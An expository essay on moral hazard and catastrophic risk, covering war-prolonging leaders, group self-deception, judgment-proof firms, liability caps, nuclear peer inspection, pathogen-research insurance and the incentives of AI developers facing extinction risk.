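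Suppose a president believes that fighting on gives him a 20 percent chance of saving himself and an 80 percent chance of total defeat, followed by prison. If a compromise peace would let him retire safely, he has good reason to accept it. But if the compromise would also send him to prison, his only chance of avoiding it is to fight on, even if another year of war kills 100,000 soldiers. Doubling the sentence for both compromise and defeat won't change his mind. The threat of prison gives him a reason to stop only if stopping early would reduce his punishment.

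In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) collected the fates of 2,130 leaders who held power between 1919 and 2003. Among those who left office under their country's normal rules, about 8 percent suffered exile, prison or death within a year. Among those removed by coups, revolts, foreign armies or similar means, 80 percent did: 41 percent went into exile, 22 percent went to prison and 18 percent died by violence. Defeat in a war or crisis raised the risk of being removed by such means but had no clear effect on the risk of losing office under the normal rules. Leaders who expect to lose an election have little to gain from a desperate war, but those who expect a coup may risk one because they are already likely to face exile, prison or death.

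Idi Amin of Uganda seems to have been in that position in 1978. He had begun to purge his inner circle, and some of his best regiments had mutinied. When the surviving mutineers fled into Tanzania, he sent troops after them and started a war. According to Goemans, people at the time agreed that Amin went to war mainly to deal with the threat from his own army. More generally, leaders who started conflicts were less likely to lose power by force. That may be partly because leaders who can choose when to fight are more secure to begin with.

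The same reasoning may explain why some leaders continue wars they expect to lose. Goemans argues that German and Russian leaders in the First World War realized that their effort was failing but kept fighting because they feared what would happen to them afterwards. The risk of losing office could not alone explain their decision. In *War and Punishment* (2000), he argues that democracies tend to leave losing wars quickly to satisfy their voters, and that autocracies tend to do so for fear that internal enemies will overthrow them. Mixed regimes, in which several groups compete for power but much of the population has no say, are the most likely to continue.

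Whether a leader prolongs a war therefore depends on how much worse his fate would be after a crushing defeat than after a modest one, not simply on how harsh the regime is. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* formalizes this idea in a model where leaders concede more for peace when losing office is less dangerous. *War outcomes and leader tenure* argues that a leader's fate also depends on whether people hold him responsible for entering the war and whether the country's institutions make him easy to remove. A successor who did not start the war may therefore find it safer to end it.

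One way to get a leader to stop is to offer him refuge abroad. *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Krcmaric 2018) calls exile a "golden parachute". Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, and Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera. Idi Amin fled Uganda in 1979 when his enemies marched on the capital, and he eventually settled in Saudi Arabia. In 2011 Muammar Gaddafi of Libya fought to the death, although several states had offered him refuge. Krcmaric reports that some commentators suspected the threat of international prosecution had kept him from leaving. Comparing Amin with Gaddafi can't show that they were right, because Gaddafi may have been too proud to leave or may have thought he could win.

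Safe exile is a kind of insurance for rulers, and a dictator who can count on it has less reason to avoid atrocities or reckless wars. Certain and severe punishment gives him more reason to avoid them, but once he has started, it gives him less reason to stop and can prolong the disaster. A government could ease this tradeoff by punishing those who stop early less severely, but it would have to persuade them that it would keep its promise, and they have good reason to distrust it.

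### When the truth is too painful to accept

The president in the example sees his odds clearly, but real people in his position may not, because ruin is unpleasant to think about. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, assumes that people care about how the future looks to them now as well as how it turns out. When they get a warning, they can accept it and stop, or explain it away and carry on. Explaining it away is more comfortable but leads to worse decisions.

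Suppose each trader on a desk will gain 10 from a strategy if it is sound and lose 10 if it isn't. At first, they think it has an 80% chance of being sound. Each trader's own choice determines a fifth of his gain or loss, and his colleagues' choices determine the rest. A warning then shows that the strategy is unsound. The table shows what one trader expects to gain or lose, depending on how he and his colleagues respond.

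| | Colleagues accept the warning and stop | Colleagues ignore it and carry on |
|---|---|---|
| He accepts it | 0 | −8 |
| He explains it away | 10 | 6 |
| How much better the future looks if he explains it away | 10 | 14 |

If his colleagues carry on and he accepts the warning, he expects a loss of 8 that he can do nothing about. Explaining the warning away restores some of his hope. When everyone on the desk ignores warnings, their lack of worry is no evidence either way, so he falls back on the original odds, which give him an average of 6.

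Suppose that if he ignores the warning, carrying on takes effort worth 1 and adds 2 to his own eventual loss. These add up to 3 whatever his colleagues do. If he values each point of hope at a quarter of a point of actual money, the comfort of ignoring the warning is worth 2.5 to him when his colleagues are realistic and 3.5 when they are in denial. He therefore accepts the warning in the first case and ignores it in the second. His colleagues' denial makes the truth harder to accept, and because everyone on the desk reasons this way, their denial can sustain itself. Bénabou calls this principle "Mutually Assured Delusion".

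If the trader worked alone, carrying on would leave him 11 worse off (the full loss of 10 plus the effort), far more than the comfort is worth, so he would stop. His judgment suffers because he is exposed to a loss that he can't prevent by himself. Larger stakes can make his judgment worse. If everyone's possible gains and losses were three times as large, ignoring the warning would leave him 7 worse off, but the comfort would be worth 7.5 even among realistic colleagues, so the whole desk would end up in denial.

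Bénabou expects the problem to be worst in close groups whose members share a common fate and can't easily leave. People who can sell their shares or change jobs find bad news easier to accept because they can escape some of its consequences. The problem also spreads from managers to employees, since employees usually depend more on their managers' decisions than managers depend on theirs. But a colleague's optimism makes bad news easier to accept if it still does some good when conditions are poor, as it might in a sports team.

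He also says the ventures most at risk are new and complex technologies or products that are usually profitable but have a small chance of disaster. Organizations can protect themselves by committing to hear dissent, for example by protecting whistle-blowers. They need to do this before bad news arrives, because once it does, everyone may prefer to silence the person who brings it.

Experiments support the assumption that a person's stake in an outcome can distort their beliefs. Bénabou cites work by Mayraz, who assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price and paid them for accurate forecasts. Their forecasts still varied with what they stood to gain. The loan officers' ratings in the earlier pay experiment are consistent with this.

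Self-deception is harder to show in whole organizations. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in its shares. They could have sold at almost any time, but most never did. Bear Stearns employees still held 30 percent of the bank's stock on its last day. Both facts fit Bénabou's theory, but employees also leave pensions alone out of habit, and Enron's false accounts hid many of the warnings.

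A study of mortgage securities by Foote and colleagues, which Bénabou also cites, is more telling. Analysts at the banks understood fairly well how much their securities would lose if house prices fell, but they thought a fall was very unlikely, even after prices had started to drop across the country. That looks more like denial than ignorance, although people can honestly misjudge an event they have never seen.

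### When personal exposure restrains

Personal exposure should make someone more careful if he believes the risk is real, can still avoid it, and would lose more by going on than by stopping. The legislators with draft-age sons probably met all three conditions. They knew what war could do to a soldier, they could vote against the draft, and most of them presumably feared more for their sons than for their seats. The bank chiefs did not see the danger in house prices, and a heavier penalty would not have changed that. A heavier penalty would restrain a president who is losing a war only if he could escape it by making peace.

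## What happens to safety when an accident would cost more than the firm could pay?

A company that stores explosives in a city could destroy property worth many times what it owns. However strict the law is, a court can't take more than the company has. Lawyers call a person or firm judgment-proof if it has too little wealth or insurance to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out how this affects safety.

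Let x be the amount a firm spends on safety, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, L the harm an accident would do and w the firm's wealth. Society does best when spending on safety plus the average harm, x + p(x)L, is as small as possible. A firm that has to pay for any harm it causes, but has only w to lose, minimizes x + p(x) × min(L, w), where min(L, w) is the smaller of L and w. The two sums are the same if the firm can pay for all the harm, but otherwise the firm ignores any harm beyond its wealth.

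Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm. Spending $2 million a year on safety would halve that chance, preventing $5 million of harm a year on average. But if the plant's owner is a firm worth $300 million, it can lose no more than that in an accident. The spending would save the firm only $1.5 million a year on average, so it does not spend the money. Only a firm worth more than $400 million would save more than it spent. If the accident would do $100 billion of harm, the same spending would prevent $500 million of harm a year on average, but the $300 million firm would still save only $1.5 million.

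Most firms can also choose how much to spend on safety. In the table's hypothetical example, spending x million dollars lowers the chance of an accident to 1 percent divided by (1 + x/2), so $2 million still halves it. An accident again causes $1 billion in harm.

| Firm's wealth | Yearly safety spending it chooses | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million or less | Nothing | 1% |
| $300 million | $0.45 million | 0.82% |
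| $600 million | $1.46 million | 0.58% |
| $1 billion or more | $2.47 million | 0.45% |

These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. If a court considers the $2 million precaution reasonable care, the firm worth $300 million can spend $2 million and owe nothing, or save the money and expect to lose $3 million (1 percent of its wealth). It therefore takes the precaution. Shavell concludes that the judgment-proof problem is less serious under negligence, although the court has to know which precautions are reasonable. A careful firm also pays nothing for accidents that happen anyway, so it may run a plant that does more harm than good.

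### What compulsory insurance changes

The firm worth $300 million has little reason to buy full insurance. A fair premium would be $10 million a year, while going uninsured costs the firm an average of $3 million a year. The other $7 million would cover harm that its victims would otherwise bear.

If the state makes the firm buy full cover anyway, the result depends on whether the insurer can check that the firm has taken the $2 million precaution. An insurer that can check will charge $5 million if the firm has taken it and $10 million if it hasn't. The firm then saves $5 million in premiums by spending $2 million, so it has the same incentive to take the precaution as if it could pay the whole billion itself.

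An insurer that can't check the firm's precautions has to charge $10 million whether or not the firm takes them. The firm has no reason to spend on safety, because the insurer covers even the $300 million the firm used to risk losing. In the table's example, the firm would stop spending $450,000 a year on safety, and the chance of an accident would rise from 0.82 to 1 percent. Shavell expects insurers to be better at checking equipment than behavior. They can easily confirm that a nuclear plant has a safety device, but they may not know how well the plant trains its operators.

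Even insurance that makes firms careless has the advantage of making them pay for the average harm before they can operate. Suppose the chemical plant earns $6 million a year before the costs of safety and accidents. Without insurance, the firm keeps the plant open because it expects to lose only $3 million. With a $10 million premium, the firm closes the plant, and society is better off.

The state could instead require every firm to own enough to pay for an accident, but this could close firms that can easily pay for the average harm. A rule demanding $1 billion in assets, for example, would close such a firm if it was worth $300 million, even if it earned $20 million a year from the plant. Shavell (2005) makes this objection in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* and adds that some insurance requirements can also exclude firms with few assets.

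### Texas makes its drillers insure

Small oil companies in Texas were a good test of the theory. When a well stops producing, someone has to seal it so it doesn't leak into groundwater. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Around 2000, a fifth of Texas's oil and gas operators had yearly revenue below about $27,000, and four-fifths were below about $1.05 million. An operator that couldn't afford to seal its wells could go bankrupt and leave them to the state.

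In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all operators to show that someone would pay for the cleanup. Many bought surety bonds, under which a private company promises to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the operator doesn't. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that bond companies look at an operator's finances and safety record before setting a price.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the rule's effects. The rule applied to each operator when it renewed its annual license between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator assigns the renewal months, so similar companies came under the rule at different times without choosing when. Output at the smallest four-fifths of firms fell by about 5 percent when the rule began to apply to them, while license renewals in other years had no measurable effect. The table lists some other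 changes.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of firms leaving the industry in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth leaving in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Wells abandoned per lease by departing firms | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| Wells abandoned per month, all departing firms | About 16 | About 3 |

After the law passed, violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 percent. Large drillers broke the rules about as often as before, so the improvement came from small ones. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs, but the statewide records don't show which firms were responsible.

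Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, in case a change in the national oil industry was the cause. That reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51 percent, but hardly changed the estimate for abandoned wells. Texas changed other oil rules at about the same time, but those changes were mostly procedural.

Part of the improvement came from a change in operators. In the year the rule took effect, 15.6 percent of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of firms changed hands, compared with 9 percent in the years around it. The firms with the worst environmental records tended to leave, and larger firms with better records took over most of their production. This suggests that some firms had stayed in business only because they could leave the cleanup to somebody else. Because the operators changed, the results don't show how much safer a given driller became.

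Bonds work less well when they are small compared with the cost of the cleanup. In 2019 the federal government held bonds averaging $2,122 per well on its land, while restoring a site cost about $71,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). The government later raised the minimum bonds, but has proposed returning the minimum for a single lease to the $10,000 it set in 1960. In Texas, the bill for wells that companies have abandoned has reached a record $202 million, as Cowan (2026) reports in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*. Deeper wells and higher costs explain part of that bill, so it doesn't mean the 2001 law failed, but a fixed bond covers less of the damage as costs rise.

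### Moving the danger to a smaller company

A large company can shield its assets from liability for an old well by selling the well to a small company. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later, and the gap was wider when the buyer was small.

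Some of these sales may have an innocent explanation. A small company with low overheads may be able to make money from a well that a large one would close. Wells sold to small firms did stay in production more often, though they produced less. The wells sold also tended to be the sellers' poorest, which might have been neglected under any owner. But low overheads give a company no obvious advantage in leaving a dead well unsealed, so that part of the pattern fits avoidance of liability better.

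Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* that manufacturers protect their assets by leaving dangerous work to small, separate companies. Some industrial diseases appear decades after a worker breathes in the dust or chemical that causes them. By the time anyone falls ill, the small company may have closed, and the manufacturer's own assets are safe. They found that small corporations multiplied in hazardous industries after American liability law became stricter in the early 1970s. They estimated that by 1980 companies' efforts to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the whole economy by roughly 20 percent.

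That estimate is open to doubt, because companies also hire small contractors to save on wages or avoid regulation. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) tested the idea on pollution spills by comparing states that introduced strict liability at different times. Small firms may have moved into riskier kinds of production, but the law did not necessarily increase their number. Overall, strict liability made spills less frequent and less severe, though this result appeared only when Alberini and Austin allowed for the possibility that states with more spills were more likely to pass strict laws.

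A company can get similar protection by putting a dangerous plant in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns, because limited liability covers parent companies too. Before 1998, several US federal appeals courts had made parents pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic site if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. That year the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting site itself. The ruling strengthened parents' protection in those courts' regions but changed little where appeals courts already took roughly that view.

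Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions, including plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste onto or into the ground than the others. The plants with protected parents made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution, but did not noticeably increase production or employment.

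The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, as one would expect if the parents were responding to the ruling. It was also larger where executives' pay rose more with share-price volatility. Akey and Appel measured routine pollution, which plants report themselves, so their results are only indirect evidence about large accidents. But they studied ordinary industrial companies, many with rich parent companies, which suggests that the judgment-proof problem isn't limited to tiny firms.

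### A legal limit on nuclear liability

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the owners of nuclear plants have to pay the public after an accident. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the cap helped attract private investment to the new industry.

The money comes in two layers. The owner must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the harm exceeds that, the owners of all large reactors in the country share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, that comes to about $15 billion, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains. The two layers total about $15.5 billion, or a little over $16 billion with a 5 percent surcharge allowed by law. The owners would pay their share in yearly installments of about $25 million per reactor, so collecting it all would take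 more than six years. They owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider further help for victims but has not promised any particular amount.

The 2011 Fukushima accident shows how far losses could exceed the American pool. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the accident's cost at 23.4 trillion yen. About 8 trillion of that is for dismantling the wrecked reactors, a cost Price-Anderson would not cover. The other 15.4 trillion, mainly for compensation and decontamination, was worth a little over $100 billion at the exchange rate of the time. The whole American pool would cover about a seventh of that.

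Critics of the cap say it is a subsidy that makes owners less careful. Probe International's *Encouraging Pollution* describes a paper that reached this conclusion about liability limits for nuclear accidents and oil spills. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely an accident is. If an accident would do $100 billion of harm, about $84 billion of that would be above the cap. The cap would then spare the owner an average of $840,000 a year in liability if the yearly chance of an accident were 1 in 100,000, or $8.4 million if it were 1 in 10,000. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 a year per reactor, less than 1 percent of the cost of the electricity from a new plant.

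Defenders see the Act as a bargain that secures compensation. Without it, victims could spend years in court trying to prove that an owner was at fault, and that owner might have only a few billion dollars. Under the Act, victims can draw on money from the whole industry, and after a serious accident the owners give up most of their legal defenses. The Supreme Court accepted this as a fair exchange in 1978.

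Japan's experience supports part of that defense, because unlimited liability did not ensure that anyone could pay for the Fukushima accident. Japanese law set no limit on what the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had to pay, but required it to have cover of only 120 billion yen. TEPCO could not pay the rest, so the state had to finance the compensation and take control of the company. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, far more than they could ever have earned, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025.

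So the cap probably matters less than its size suggests, since an owner that can't pay $100 billion would ignore most of the harm even without it. The cap matters more for the largest owners, if a court would let victims collect from the parent company. The pool also does little for safety. After a very large accident, the owner's insurer pays the first $500 million, and the owner then pays $158 million per reactor, the same as owners that had no part in the accident. An owner has a stronger reason to be careful because an accident may destroy its plant. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania ruined a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion.

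### Nuclear operators inspect one another

Three Mile Island also frightened companies that had no connection with the plant, because every operator would lose if the public turned against nuclear power or regulators closed similar reactors. Their fear was realistic, as the response to Fukushima later showed. By May 2012 Japan had shut down all its reactors, including those the earthquake had not damaged, and Germany immediately closed eight of its seventeen after the accident.

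An operator in this position has reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every American nuclear plant. Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute is titled *Hostages of Each Other*.

One of its first jobs was to spread information. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but recovered in time. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators made a similar mistake because nobody had effectively warned them.

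INPO's teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years to check equipment and watch people work. They grade the plant, and chief executives see how their plants compare with others in the industry. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, also uses the grades in setting premiums. The grades give the insurer information about training and conduct, which are hard for an outsider to judge.

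INPO's persuasion did not always work. It had complained for years about poor management at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, before the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Without a regulator able to close the plant, the owner might have kept ignoring its peers' complaints.

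Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one by the early 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also tightened its rules in those years and operators gained experience. A study would need similar reactors outside the system to separate these causes, and the United States had none.

The shared insurance pool can't have been the main motive either. In 1979 an owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor, much less than the owner would have lost if its own plant had to close. The risk of being hurt by another company's accident gives each company a reason to inspect the others, but not necessarily to be more careful itself, since it would still like to save money at its own plant while the rest pay for safety. The operators could agree on inspection more easily because there were only a few dozen of them, and most had a local monopoly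 and lost nothing by sharing what they knew.

### What BP paid for an oil spill with a $75 million cap

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. US law made the companies responsible for an offshore well pay the full cost of the cleanup, but capped their liability for other damage, such as lost fishing income, at $75 million. BP, which held the largest share in the well, said it would not use the cap and set aside $20 billion for claims. By early 2018, BP estimated the total cost of the disaster at about $65 billion, including cleanup, fines and settlements.

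BP's decision was less generous than it looks. The cap doesn't apply if a company is grossly negligent or breaks a federal safety rule, and in 2014 a judge found that BP had been grossly negligent. BP also wanted to keep drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, and with shares worth around $180 billion before the explosion, it was rich enough to pay. Transocean, which owned the rig, tried to limit its liability to about $27 million under an 1851 shipping law, though it later paid far more in settlements.

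A small company that caused the same spill as BP would have gone bankrupt, whatever the liability cap. Abolishing the cap would therefore make large companies pay more, but small ones would still be unable to pay for all the damage. The government instead raised the cap to about $168 million in 2023, roughly a quarter of 1 percent of what BP paid.

BP's case is also a warning against relying too much on liability. The company stood to lose tens of billions of dollars, yet its managers still accepted shortcuts on the well. Like the bank chiefs who kept their shares in 2007, they seem not to have believed that a disaster was likely. The presidential commission that investigated the spill recommended that the industry create a safety institute modeled on INPO. It also noted that oil companies compete and are reluctant to share what they know. In 2011 the industry set up a Center for Offshore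 Safety within its main trade association, so the center was less independent than the commission had wanted.

### Insuring research that could start a pandemic

Some laboratories make dangerous viruses more transmissible in order to study how a pandemic might begin. If such a virus escaped, the harm could exceed the wealth of any university. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some of this work and commissioned a study of its risks and benefits. The study estimated the risks numerically but could describe the benefits only in words, so nobody could calculate whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

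Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, propose to deal with this by putting a price on the risk and adding it to the cost of the project. If an experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that would do $10 trillion of harm, the price would be $10 million. A funder deciding on a $1 million grant would then have to ask whether the experiment was worth $11 million, or whether a safer one could answer the same question. Scientists would still judge the science, as they do now.

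The price could come from an official assessment or from the market. To get a market price, the state would make laboratories liable for accidents and require them to buy insurance. Insurers would then have to estimate the risk, and they would have a reason to get it right because their own money would be at stake. They could also offer lower premiums for better ventilation or for working with a weakened strain, which would reward laboratories for precautions that no regulator had thought of.

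Estimating the risk is very hard, though. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who did such work, replied that his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once every 33 billion years. Car insurers can correct a bad estimate by counting crashes, but an insurer of this research might collect premiums for decades without learning whether it had charged enough.

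Insurers sometimes refuse to cover a risk they can't estimate. The market for pollution insurance collapsed in the 1980s, and American regulators gave up developing a rule to require producers of hazardous waste to show they could pay for cleanups, according to *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance* (1987). If insurers refused to cover research on pathogens, making insurance compulsory would amount to banning the research. Claimants would also have to prove which laboratory a virus came from, and scientists can disagree for years about where a pandemic began.

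The insurer may be judgment-proof as well. A company with $5 billion of capital can't lose more than $5 billion, even if the pandemic does $10 trillion of harm. If the chance of that pandemic is one in a million each year, the insurer's average loss is $5,000 a year, so competition could push the premium close to that instead of $10 million. The laboratory would then have insurance and still pay almost nothing for the risk. Sharing the policy among many insurers would help only a little, because all the world's reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) together have less than $1 trillion of capital. If the state promised to pay the rest without charging for it, the insurers would have little reason to care how large the disaster might be.

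An official charge avoids this difficulty, because the state can collect $10 million a year without anyone having to hold $10 trillion. No one has to prove afterwards which laboratory was responsible, either. But the charge, like a bank's fee for deposit insurance, encourages care only if it varies with the risk, so the state needs inspectors who can tell whether a laboratory has taken useful precautions.

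## Does it restrain developers that they could die in the catastrophe too?

A laboratory that starts a pandemic can't pay for the damage, but its staff could die in it. This suggests a reassuring argument that nobody would risk human extinction for profit, because they would die too. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) describes a similar intuition as widely held, that a large enough disaster from artificial intelligence (AI) will restrain people from racing toward it. In 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, yet all three went on building more powerful systems.

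The prospect of dying in the catastrophe does give developers some reason for restraint. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites the philosopher Toby Ord for the view that states have seldom used biological weapons partly because the germs could easily infect the side that released them. Most of the usual ways of escaping a loss also fail in a catastrophe that kills everyone, since limited liability doesn't protect anyone from dying and no state would be left to rescue the company.

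A 70-year-old developer probably won't live to see a catastrophe that comes thirty years after the decision. And a disaster that kills one person in ten may spare those who can afford to escape it. The argument that developers are restrained by the risk to their own lives is therefore strongest for a catastrophe that would come soon and leave no survivors.

### Two shares

Suppose a project brings the world a benefit B and has a probability p of causing a harm L. The developer receives a share s of the benefit and bears a share d of the harm. He expects to gain sB and to lose p × dL, so he goes ahead if

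p < (s/d) × (B/L).

Society gets the whole benefit and bears the whole harm, so it would want the project only if p is below B/L. A developer whose share of the benefit is twice his share of the harm will accept twice as much risk as society would. The same ratio of shares made leaders too ready for war in Jackson and Morelli's model.

If a developer's share of the harm equals his share of the benefit, he chooses as society would, however small the shares are. If his share of the harm is larger, he is too cautious. A doctor who tests a new vaccine on herself bears most of the possible harm, while millions of strangers could benefit, so she may refuse a test that is worth running.

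If we know that the developer could die, we know only that d is above zero. To predict whether he will be careful enough, we also need to know what he stands to gain.

### One life against eight billion

Suppose an AI project has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. It would be worth $100 trillion to the world and $1 billion to its leader, who values his own survival at $10 billion. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. The table applies that figure to eight billion people.

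| | The leader | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the project | $1 billion | $100 trillion |
| Loss in a catastrophe | $10 billion | $80,000 trillion |
| Average loss at a 1 percent risk | $100 million | $800 trillion |
| Highest risk worth taking | 10 percent | 0.125 percent |

The leader goes ahead, although the average loss to the world is eight times the benefit. His own life is worth a thousand times as much to him as a stranger's is worth in the calculation, yet he still accepts 80 times too much risk. This is moral hazard, even though he would die with everyone else. If he is entirely selfish, the other deaths don't affect his decision, and he would accept the same 10 percent risk if the accident could kill only him. Like the chemical firm, which ignored any harm beyond its own wealth, he would ignore any harm beyond the loss of his own life.

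Few people are that selfish. Suppose the leader also counts other people's gains and losses, but at one hundred-thousandth of their full value, so he values a stranger's life at $100. Other people's benefits then add $1 billion to his gain, their deaths add $800 billion to his loss, and the highest risk he will accept falls from 10 percent to about 0.25 percent. With these figures, slight concern for strangers restrains him far more than fear of his own death does.

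Prices like these have serious limits. The $10 million figure comes from what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in their risk of dying, so multiplying it by the world's population is not reliable. The total in the table is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. Jones calculates that at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. He also estimates that during the Covid-19 pandemic the country in effect gave up about 4 percent of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If giving up that output removed the whole risk, the implied value is at most about $1.3 million a life.

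If a life is valued at $1.3 million, the world's average loss in the example would be about $104 trillion, and the project would nearly break even. Whether the world should accept a 1 percent risk therefore depends on the dollar value of a life, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. The gap between the risk the leader would accept and the risk society would accept depends less on that value, because even at the lower value he would accept about ten times as much risk as society.

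The American figure is also too high for countries where people have less money to spend on safety, but lowering it for them would mean counting poor people's lives for less. The total leaves out people not yet born. The leader might take a 1 percent risk of death for $100 million but refuse an even chance of death for any sum, so his $10 billion isn't a price at which he would sell his life.

### How much risk would everyone accept?

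Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. Everyone in his model shares the gains and the danger equally, so population size does not affect the answer. Any risk the society accepts in the model is one it would choose for itself, so it is not moral hazard.

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The risk costs 6 percent of a year's consumption, less than the gain, so it is worth starting. At a 2 percent risk the cost is 12 percent, and society should stop at once. (Jones says that he made up both risks to illustrate the tradeoff.)

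As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them. At a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, they should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, which economists call log utility, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three risk of extinction over that period.

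Many economists assume that the appeal of extra wealth fades faster than log utility implies. Jones measures how fast it fades with a number called gamma, which is 1 for log utility. When gamma is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and an average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that infinite wealth could provide. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 percent richer and has run a 4 percent risk.

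In a second version, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. In two columns, the AI also halves the death rate from other causes, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| How fast extra consumption loses its appeal | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
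|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (gamma 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (gamma 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (gamma 3) | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer life makes such a difference because, in the model, extra years of life don't lose value as extra consumption does. The effect of giving more weight to the future depends on whether AI extends life. With infinite consumption and a gamma of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if death rates stay the same. If they halve, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because so many future people would also live longer.

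These cutoffs are only as reliable as Jones's assumptions. He notes that he leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the technology is less dangerous. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people would consider the risk of extinction much worse.

Jones's analysis gives some support to the idea that developers' own risk of dying restrains them. He notes that rich people should be less willing to take such gambles, because more consumption would do little for them. A billionaire who cared only about consumption would then be more cautious than most of the people he endangers. The prospect of a longer life could reverse this. A reader commenting on the online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people)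 quickly could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

How much the risk of dying restrains developers can depend on their age. Suppose that launching such a system now carries a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, that waiting ten years would cut the risk to 2 percent, and that success would end death from aging. A 70-year-old leader with a 30 percent chance of dying during the wait has a 90 percent chance of surviving if he launches now and a 69 percent chance if he waits. For a student with a 1 percent chance of dying in those years, the figures are 90 and 97 percent. Both would die in the catastrophe, but only the leader improves his chance of surviving by launching now. If he does so without giving her interests their full weight, that is moral hazard, because she bears a risk taken mainly for his benefit.

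### When a rival will go ahead anyway

So far, the leader could avoid the catastrophe by stopping. Now suppose a rival will go ahead whatever he does, with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. If the leader joins the race, the risk rises to 22 percent, and he has an even chance of winning his $1 billion if everyone survives. Joining raises his expected loss by $200 million and his expected gain by $390 million, so he joins. He would refuse the same 22 percent risk if he were the only one who could build the project.

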